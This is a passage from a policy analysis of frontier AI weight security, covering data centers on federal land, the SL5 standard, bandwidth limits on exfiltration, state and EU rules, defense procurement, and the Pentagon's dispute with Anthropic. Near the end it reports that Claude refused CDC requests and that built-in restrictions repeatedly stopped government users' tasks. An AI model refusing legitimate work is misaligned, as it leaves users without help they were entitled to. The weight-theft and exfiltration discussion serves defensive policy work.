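- **Paducah, Kentucky.** The department chose Brookfield, an investment company, to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus at another former uranium plant. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and expects construction to finish in 2031.
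- **Savannah River, South Carolina.** Amentum, an engineering contractor, won the right to negotiate a lease for a data center with two gigawatts of its own power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).
- **Oak Ridge, Tennessee.** The department received proposals but turned them down for now, as Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now*, reported in August 2026. A spokesperson said it would concentrate on completing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah.
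- **Idaho National Laboratory.** Progress there is unclear.

Security does not seem to have driven these choices. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes an effort to build faster and overcome local opposition. Lyons-Burt's *How DOE Is Tackling the Data Center Power Crunch* (2026) presents federal land as one answer to an electricity shortage. DOE's Paducah announcement covers jobs, power and investment but no security terms, though the lease may contain some.

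In October 2025 the Air Force also invited companies to bid for unused land at five bases. The land a base can spare is often near its edge, so the guards who protect the aircraft may not protect a tenant's computers.

Trump's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, has more explicit security rules. It directs the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers, scientific data and AI models of its national laboratories, and to vet outside users. Those rules protect the government's own platform, but a developer can take part and still train its commercial models elsewhere under its own security rules.

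### Is there a standard for high-security data centers?

The AI Action Plan used "high-security data centers" narrowly, to mean places where the military and intelligence agencies could run AI on their most sensitive data. The plan recommended that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), among others, write technical standards for facilities that could resist attacks by the most capable states. A company training a commercial model would have to meet those standards only if a law, lease or contract required it.

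No finished US standard for AI data center security has appeared. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft that Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published in July, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to other work, so the Energy Department could not use it to write lease terms for them. Guo and Tomlinson call the framework for a whole data center "an ongoing effort." The agenda for a NIST (2026) workshop lists talks on that framework, a RAND standard for SL3 and the SL5 standard. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has already published requirements for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

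Biden's order would have had the same gap. It required officials to choose from "available standards and guidelines," and FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) concludes that the most widely used ones were not designed for AI training. Revoking the order therefore removed less immediate protection than its text suggests. The larger loss was a way to make tenants follow better standards once those were written.

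IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends publishing a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to defenses against states. Officials could then refer to the standard in purchasing rules and in export conditions for data centers abroad.

### What would a fence and guards stop?

Commercial data centers already have fences, guards and locked server rooms. The comparison below assumes a federal site where government guards protect the tenant's buildings.

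| Attack route | Usual commercial protection | What federal guards add |
|---|---|---|
| Physical entry | Private guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors | Much: armed response, wider buffer, restricted access |
| Tampered hardware | Trust in suppliers, some testing on delivery | Little: tampering usually happens before delivery |
| Remote intrusion | Firewalls, monitoring, login controls | Nothing |
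| Insiders | Background checks, access limits, activity logs | Some: searches can catch a person carrying out a drive |
| Emanations | Usually little | Some: distance weakens the signals |

Guards can't keep out every physical threat either. The Energy Department expects Paducah to create about 8,000 construction jobs, and a spy with one of those jobs could enter with a valid pass and hide a device in a wall. Guards would also let in a truck carrying chips that someone had altered at the factory.

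The network is the biggest gap, because a tenant that sells access to its models needs an internet connection wherever its building stands. Inside the building, a separate management network lets operators restart machines and replace their built-in software, and FAI warns that a breach of that network can spread across a whole cluster. Attackers could also target the controls for power and cooling, which WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists among the things that make US data centers attractive to foreign adversaries.

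Guards in Kentucky would also have little effect on researchers who log in remotely from San Francisco. Some weights may never have been at the guarded site. *Security*, the May 2025 talk, described researchers who still kept weights on their own machines.

Emanations are the radio signals and power fluctuations that computers give off as they work, which a spy can sometimes turn back into data. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver one kilometer away picks up about 1/400 of what it would at 50 meters. The SL5 standard requires shielded racks that weaken signals far more, by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. Distance also doesn't protect against a receiver that an insider has placed in the next room.

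### Designs meant to resist a state

The most detailed public design is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to it, though that does not mean they endorse all of it. It relies on layers of isolation:

1. The developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Sites can link to each other only through encrypted lines.
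2. Inside that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves," each in a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code runs there, and nobody can write and run code on the spot.
3. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted drives.
4. Two approved people must be present in the protected area at all times. Everyone else needs an escort.
5. The developer inspects samples of its AI chips before accepting them, and the chips keep data encrypted except while they compute.

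None of this requires federal land. The developer's security chief can approve the building, and the standard's construction rules are based on those for SCIFs. But the standard also identifies things a government could add, including better staff vetting, encryption equipment reserved for government and its contractors, and access to a program of trusted chip factories.

Parts of the design do not exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the computer around them for some protections that should be built into the AI chip itself under the standard. The standard also leaves open whether a developer could train one model across several sites if it had to move large amounts of data by hand, and whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned.

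RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that companies could build an SL5 facility today. The two views are compatible because RAND's facility would only run finished models, not train new ones. It would use data diodes, which physically restrict data to traveling in one direction, along with fixed software and tightly restricted entry. RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response, but acknowledges that these restrictions make it unsuitable for many other uses.

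The closed network in the SL5 standard suits a company that uses its models for AI research and earns more from using them internally than from customers. For now, developers that depend on sales would need to keep a less protected copy of any model they sell.

### How long would it take to copy a model?

The limit on outgoing data caps how much an attacker can steal over the network, however clever the attack. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes this way.

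Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, for a total of one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief using the full capacity of a link that carries R bits per second would need T = (8 × 10¹²) / R seconds to copy the model. Suppose also that each user receives 50 tokens of text per second at four bytes per token, or 1,600 bits per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the model | Users it could serve at once |
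|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 6.25 million |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 625 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 62 |

A thief who hides in ordinary traffic has to send data more slowly. The theft would take about nine days using 1 percent of the one-gigabit link and 25 years using 1 percent of the one-megabit link. A bandwidth limit is therefore a strong defense for a research network with a few hundred users but a weak one for a popular public service. The SL5 standard does not specify a limit and leaves each developer to set its own.

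Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that this can cut the time needed from months to days, so a careful developer would set its limit well below what the table suggests. Developers can also compress their outgoing text. Text generally shrinks more than weights do, so a developer can then lower the limit without cutting off as many users. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

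The limit does not protect research methods. A ten-kilobyte description of a training technique would pass through the one-megabit link in less than a tenth of a second.

### Cost, delay, leverage and concentration

Nobody has published a reliable price for an SL5 data center. If the extra security added 5 percent to the cost of a $100 billion campus, it would come to $5 billion, and few developers would pay that voluntarily. A developer could protect a tenth of the campus for about $500 million and keep only its strongest models there. Public money could fund research that benefits every developer, such as chips that leak fewer signals. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

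The objection about delay is harder to answer. The group behind the SL5 standard wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but Paducah will not be finished until 2031. Adding security requirements now could push that date back. Leaving them out could be worse, because a developer cannot easily add shielding to a finished building or protections to a finished chip. The Energy Department was still completing its leases in late August 2026, and it can negotiate security terms far more easily before it signs than afterward.

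AI companies that lease government land also have reason to worry about the government as a landlord. Biden's conditions would have given officials a say over a tenant's investors and a claim to buy its models. Under Trump's order, the Energy and Interior departments consult the Commerce Department on which companies get sites, so a company that falls out with the administration might not get one. A lease could limit the grounds for eviction and send disputes to a court or an arbitrator. Private land offers only partial protection from this kind of pressure. The government's June 2026 directive led Anthropic to shut off two models, even though the government owned none of the buildings they ran in.

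The last objection is that a few giant federal campuses would give an enemy fewer and better targets. This is a good argument about sabotage, since an attack on the power supply of a 1.8-gigawatt campus could halt a large share of a developer's work. But having fewer sites helps against theft, because every additional site that holds the weights gives a spy another place to steal them. A developer could keep the weights of its strongest models at one or two well-protected sites and spread the rest of its computing more widely. Private campuses are growing to a similar size, so staying off federal land would not avoid the problem.

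## What security do frontier AI laws and codes require?

If a developer builds on private land, officials cannot use a federal lease to set security terms, so any duty to protect its models has to come from government contracts or general law. California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules that mention the security of model weights, but none requires a developer to show that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

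### The rules compared

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| Who must have a security plan | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if group revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models with "systemic risk," which the EU presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
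| What they must protect | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights | The model and its physical infrastructure |
| Against whom | "Internal or external parties" | "Internal or external parties" | Non-state hackers, insiders and "other expected threat actors" |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services receives reports, attorney general sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general sues | The European Commission's AI Office |
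| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces in full, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." The framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers. "Unreleased" most naturally means weights the developer has not published for download, so the clause probably also covers models that customers use online. The clause does not mention research methods.

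SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that truthfully described weak practices would comply. But a developer must follow the practices it publishes, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. Developers may redact details that would help attackers, as long as they keep the full text for five years. They don't have to send the full text to the state, so officials may know little more than the public does about how a developer protects its model weights.

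New York's rules are nearly the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had objected that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical. The wording differs slightly, however. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" security, while California's law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" security. The difference could grow,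 because New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

New York also requires privately held developers to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. This could reveal a foreign investor, but the disclosure clause does not give the state power to reject one.

California and New York both considered stronger language. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill required reasonable protection against "advanced persistent threats," the security industry's usual term for state hackers and others of similar skill. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that required cybersecurity protections to take "sophisticated actors" into account. The 2026 rewrite removed that requirement.

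### Does the European code cover state attackers?

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" without defining it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers could do to meet that duty. Signing is voluntary, and developers may prove compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

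A signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include non-state hackers, whom the code defines as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This is almost exactly the outside attacker in RAND's SL3. The goal must also include insiders, including industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. An engineer planted by a foreign service would therefore probably fall within the goal, even though the goal does not have to cover the service's own hackers.

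The code covers state hackers only as "other expected threat actors." A developer would now struggle to argue that it does not expect them, since the NSA has said publicly that foreign intelligence services are targeting US AI companies. But the code does not specify how capable a state attacker the developer must plan for, so a company could name states in its security goal and prepare only for their routine operations.

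The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) was more demanding than the final text in two ways. It committed signatories to meet at least SL3 on RAND's scale and to work toward SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to stop states. It also protected "algorithmic insights," training data and training code along with the weights. The final security commitment names no level and no longer commits signatories to work toward stopping state attackers, and its detailed controls mostly concern the weights. The final text still cites RAND's scale as an example of guidance against which developers can compare their defenses when they report to the AI Office.

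The controls are still much more specific than anything in the state laws. They include:

- a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
- strong encryption whenever the developer stores or moves them;
- a review, at least every six months, of which people and programs have access;
- limits on how fast data can leave through interfaces to the model;
- background checks on anyone who could reach the weights;
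- mock attacks and periodic tests of employees' integrity.

A developer may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. It is also exempt from the security commitment for a model less capable than one that is already free to download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

The focus on weights leaves other sensitive information less protected. Linwei Ding took files about Google's chips and networking. A register of weights or an alert on copying them would not have detected this, but the monitoring software that the code requires on all networks and devices might have.

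### If a state steals weights and nobody is hurt

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer that operates in all three places discovers that a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody has been injured, and the developer has signed the EU code.

**California** requires developers to report the theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury," which makes it a "critical safety incident." The developer then has 15 days from discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services. A 24-hour deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if it already qualifies as a critical safety incident.

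**New York** uses the same definition and also requires no report. If an incident did qualify, the developer would have 72 hours to report it to the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

**The EU code** requires an initial report to the AI Office within five days, or by March 6, unless circumstances are exceptional. Samwald and colleagues specifically included unauthorized access to weights among the breaches signatories must report. The developer would have to give the dates, the chain of events and its response. It would then have to update the report every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that had not signed the code could argue that it did not have to report, because the AI Act itself defines a serious incident by harms such as death or serious damage to property.

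**US federal law** does not generally require companies to report security incidents to the FBI or the NSA. A company with a facility clearance must report suspected espionage to the FBI. A company listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors about a breach within four business days of deciding it is material, though the attorney general can allow a delay for national security reasons.

As a result, an American developer without a security clearance could have to report a Chinese or Russian theft to officials in Brussels but not to the US agencies best placed to respond. Most developers would presumably call the FBI anyway, but one worried about its reputation or an upcoming share sale might wait.

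Requiring reports only after an injury is a poor fit for thefts of frontier weights. The report comes too late to help other developers check for the same intruder, and it may be impossible to prove that the stolen copy caused a particular injury, especially if the thief runs it in secret. The limit is sensible for software faults, which are common, because it keeps trivial incidents away from a small state office, but weight thefts should be rare. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have handled them better by making a theft reportable within 72 hours if it showed an increased risk of critical harm.

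California's officials might still learn of the theft from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of such incidents if they tell the attorney general that the company has broken the law, for example by ignoring its published security practices. To help determine which employees are protected, the law uses a wider definition of an incident, which includes a theft of weights that causes loss of property. This wider definition does not require the company to report the theft.

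### Are the penalties large enough to matter?

In the earlier example, an advanced security program cost $50 million and cut the risk of theft from 20 to 5 percent, which saved the developer only $15 million on average. Even if every theft led to a $1 million fine, the program would save only another $150,000 on average.

EU fines could change the decision. A company with €20 billion in worldwide sales faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If every theft led to that fine, the program would save another €90 million and easily pay for itself. But the AI Office can fine a developer for inadequate protection, not just because its weights were stolen. A signatory that had prepared for ten criminal hackers and lost its weights to a state could argue that it had done what the code asked. The AI Office could reject this argument, because following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with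 the Act.

There has been little time for enforcement. New York's law is not yet in force. The European Commission gained enforcement powers over new models in August 2026 and will gain them over existing models in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). California's law has applied for almost a year, and it is unclear whether the attorney general has opened any case about model weights. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual summaries of incident reports in 2027, but these need not include a theft that injured nobody.

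### What Congress has done

In June 2025, Representative Darin LaHood introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. According to congress.wiki (2025), the bill would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" covering weaknesses in data centers and at leading developers, the assets that would do the most harm if stolen, and ways to detect and stop attacks. The NSA would also have had to consider when security needs might become great enough to require heavy government involvement, and to outline a plan for highly secure AI systems run by the government.

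A narrower version, without the plan for government-run systems, became law that December as section 6601 of the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the NSA director to publish guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by "nation-state adversaries." The guidance must identify weak points in the technology and its supply chain, and strategies to prevent, detect and recover from attacks.

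This is the only provision here that directly addresses state attackers, but it places no duty on developers. It gives the NSA no deadline and lets the director decide who receives the guidance and whether to classify it. It is unclear what the agency has produced. Guidance may already be circulating in secret, which would help companies with cleared staff but leave everyone else unable to judge it. The NSA's public warning in September 2026 was about distillation, which requires different defenses from weight theft.

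Developers have been more willing to accept publication duties than fixed security requirements. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked for new security standards for AI computing clusters and purchasing rules to encourage their adoption. It endorsed SB 53 that September. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it followed the EU code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under that proposal, a company that chose the code would have taken on more specific security commitments than SB 53 contains, but one that chose the federal agreement might not have taken on any.

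The state rules may not last. Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the National Law Review notes. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and called for a federal law to override them. Only a court or Congress could cancel a state law, so the order did not cancel any by itself. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Both states can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if it is at least roughly as strict.

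If Congress overrode both state laws without adding a security clause, developers would no longer be legally required to publish and follow a plan for protecting model weights. Reporting would change less, because neither state requires developers to report a theft that injures nobody.

### Fixed standards or a company's own plan?

The best argument for letting developers write their own security plans is that nobody has finished a standard that a law could impose. A list of required controls could also become outdated while companies kept spending money to comply with it. Attackers would also know from the list which defenses to expect.

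The weakness of a self-written plan is that the company can change it. Under SB 53, a developer that weakens its security practices has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and no official has to approve either. Anthropic made such a change before the law existed. Shortly before adopting its stricter security standard in May 2025, it narrowed the set of insiders the standard was meant to stop. The company may have had good reasons, since defending against every skilled insider is extremely hard, but no outside regulator had a say in the decision.

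Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to set formal standards, including minimum measures, and enforce them. The advocacy group also objects that SB 53 lacks a way to stay up to date. California's Department of Technology reviews the law's key definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

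A law could reconcile these positions. Every developer needs to know where copies of its weights are, encrypt them and limit who can access them, and the law could require those measures now without waiting for a complete standard. Companies could keep writing their own plans for newer and more expensive defenses. The EU code comes close to this arrangement, though its controls bind only companies that chose to sign.

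### Testing against a state

A minimum list would still not show whether a developer could stop a state, and no current AI law includes a public test of that. Mock attacks are the obvious method, but a few failed attacks are weak evidence of security. If each attack independently succeeds with probability q, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. Three attacks would still have about a 5 percent chance of all failing if q were 63 percent, and so would ten attacks if q were 26 percent. It would take 59 failed attacks to rule out, by the same 5 percent standard, a q above 5 percent.

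Even that would require testers as skilled as the spies, which commercial testers are not. Publishing the detailed results would also help real attackers.

Banking regulation offers a partial model. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, major financial firms generally have to let testers attack their live systems with the methods of real hacking groups at least every three years. Supervisors see the findings, which are not made public. Under a similar rule for AI developers, the NSA or an allied agency could supply some of the methods. Regulators could publish how capable an attacker each developer was tested against and whether it fixed the weaknesses found, without describing them.

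## Can government contracts make developers more secure?

A government can also set security terms as a customer. If an agency may use only products that meet a security standard, a seller has to meet it or lose the sale. US agencies already buy cloud services this way, and Congress has told the Defense Department to write similar terms for AI. Such terms work only if the standard protects what spies want to steal, and if developers want government business enough to pay for compliance.

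### What the existing standards certify

Federal agencies generally buy cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The seller draws a boundary around the systems that make up the service, then applies security controls from a NIST catalogue, such as encryption, activity logs and deadlines for fixing flaws. The Moderate level requires about 320 controls and the High level about 410. An outside assessor tests the controls, and the seller keeps reporting on its security after approval. The Defense Department adds its own impact levels (IL).

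| Level | Information the service may hold |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP Low | Information whose loss would do limited harm |
| FedRAMP Moderate | Information whose loss would do serious harm |
| FedRAMP High | Unclassified information whose loss could be catastrophic |
| IL2 | Public and other low-sensitivity defense information |
| IL4 | Controlled but unclassified information |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems |
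| IL6 | Information classified up to Secret |

All these levels depend on how sensitive the government's data is, whereas RAND's security levels depend on how capable the attacker is. A High authorization therefore does not correspond to any particular RAND level, and the assessor does not check whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model.

### Where the boundary runs

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets customers build OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI got the authorization through 20x, a newer route that relies more on automated evidence. FedRAMP (2025) wanted the second phase of 20x to make it easier for many agencies to reuse one approval, which would make approval more valuable to a seller.

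OpenAI's FedRAMP authorization covers particular products, not the company as a whole. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes them as versions of its commercial products that initially lack some features. FedRAMP's public marketplace shows a separate certification for each "cloud service offering".

OpenAI's public descriptions do not show the full boundary, but FedRAMP's 20x rules cover systems likely to handle federal customers' data or affect its security. A cluster that trains OpenAI's next model would normally hold no such data, so it probably falls outside the boundary, along with most researchers' laptops and experiments. An assessor could argue that the cluster should be included because a saboteur there could plant a hidden flaw in a model that agencies later use, but OpenAI mentions only the two products.

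Assessors may see even less of Anthropic's own systems. Precision Federal, a guide for contractors, lists Claude on Amazon's government cloud at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5. Amazon runs that service, so many of the controls are Amazon's. On Defense Department systems, Anthropic only supplies the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

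### What Congress told the Pentagon to add

Besides the NSA guidance, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 has four relevant sections:

- **Section 1512** required a security policy for the department's own AI by mid-June 2026 and a report by August 31, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. The policy must address risks such as poisoned training data and unauthorized access, the Congressional Research Service notes.
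- **Section 1513** requires a framework for the physical and digital security of AI that the department buys.
- **Section 1532** bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and from certain countries, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). It keeps foreign products out but does not make US developers more secure.
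- **Section 1533** requires a common method for assessing AI models, including security requirements, by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

Section 1513 could do the most for developers' security. Its definition of covered technology includes model weights and training data, according to OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, says the section's framework must address theft, tampering and risks from staff. LexBlog reports that the framework will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a defense contract, and that officials must weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI down.

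Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must write the framework into its purchasing rules and its existing cybersecurity certification for contractors. Congress required a status report by June 16, 2026, but set no deadline for making these changes. The department does not appear to have published the framework or proposed a rule. The existing certification took almost six years to go from a law passed in December 2019 to contracts in November 2025. At that pace, the AI terms would not reach contracts until late 2031.

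Under earlier defense security rules, some companies accepted the terms without making the effort to comply, while those that prepared early gained an advantage over competitors, according to the law firm Freshfields. The same advantage should motivate AI developers, but only if officials check compliance.

The framework covers AI that the department acquires, so it may also leave out the most valuable target, an unreleased model that no agency has bought. Officials could close this gap by requiring sellers to protect every copy of the product's model weights, as well as the clusters where they train its successor.

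The department moved much faster on a different contract term. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts. Anthropic was already resisting that demand.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control.

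In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Anthropic publicly refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. Parloff (2026) calls the designation "unprecedented"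 in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defense code | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Possible culprit | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Possible act | Sabotaging, adding malicious functions or otherwise "subverting" a system | Much the same, plus extracting data or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
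| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, which left the department's distrust of the company as its only reason.

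Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract, and that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found evidence that the security rationale was a pretext. Michael was negotiating the contract when he wrote the risk assessment, and the day after the designation he told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

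In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had repeatedly stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the act does not require bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress had written it to stop deceptive and subversive conduct.

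The wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary." The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. They also viewed the evidence differently. Lin noted that Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had told the department it did not object to the overseas operation.

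On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November. Meanwhile, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. But Lin struck down the other designation and the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

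### The government's case

The military has good reason not to depend on a supplier that reserves the right to refuse lawful uses. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will do the job. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the D.C. Circuit majority also held that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the risks. If the department only stopped buying Claude directly, contractors could still build it into military software.

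These are strong reasons to choose another supplier, but weaker reasons for a supply-chain designation. Lin agreed that the department could choose another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point at the appeals hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department never explained why ordinary purchasing rules could not deal with subcontractors.

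Government lawyers also said that the section 3252 designation would let contractors use Claude to write software for national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a tampered model could plant flaws in the code it writes.

### What the dispute does to trust

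Unless the full court reverses the September ruling, the defense secretary can respond to a contract dispute with an American company by using a law designed largely to keep out hostile suppliers. Anthropic says in its petition that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling creates risks for technology companies that want to work with national security agencies.

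NSPM-11 directed the same defense secretary, among other officials, to offer developers security partnerships. A developer that accepts help has to show officials where its defenses are weak, and it may worry that they will use that knowledge against it in the next contract dispute. That could make it less willing to let the NSA test its network or vet its staff.

There is little sign so far that developers have stopped cooperating. In April, a month after the designation, Anthropic briefed several agencies on its Mythos model. News reports indicated that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. Developers may be telling officials less than they otherwise would, which outsiders could not easily detect.

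Partnership agreements could reduce developers' worry that disclosing weaknesses will hurt their chances of winning contracts. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 generally stops agencies from using the threat information they receive to regulate a company's lawful activities. A partnership agreement could similarly keep a developer's disclosures from purchasing officials, with an exception for evidence of foreign control. The government would sometimes award contracts without considering a relevant weakness, but it would probably learn about more weaknesses overall.

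The dispute also weakens developers' incentive to pay for compliance with security standards, because it shows that they can lose government business over an unrelated disagreement. Anthropic lost the department's business even though it had its clearance and Claude had its authorizations.

### How much is the business worth?

Anthropic's defense agreement had a $200 million ceiling and was worth at most $100 million a year. That was no more than about 0.7 percent of the company's revenue, which it said was running at about $14 billion a year when it raised funding in February 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling. Civilian agencies were paying even less, since OpenAI and Anthropic had offered them a year's access for $1.

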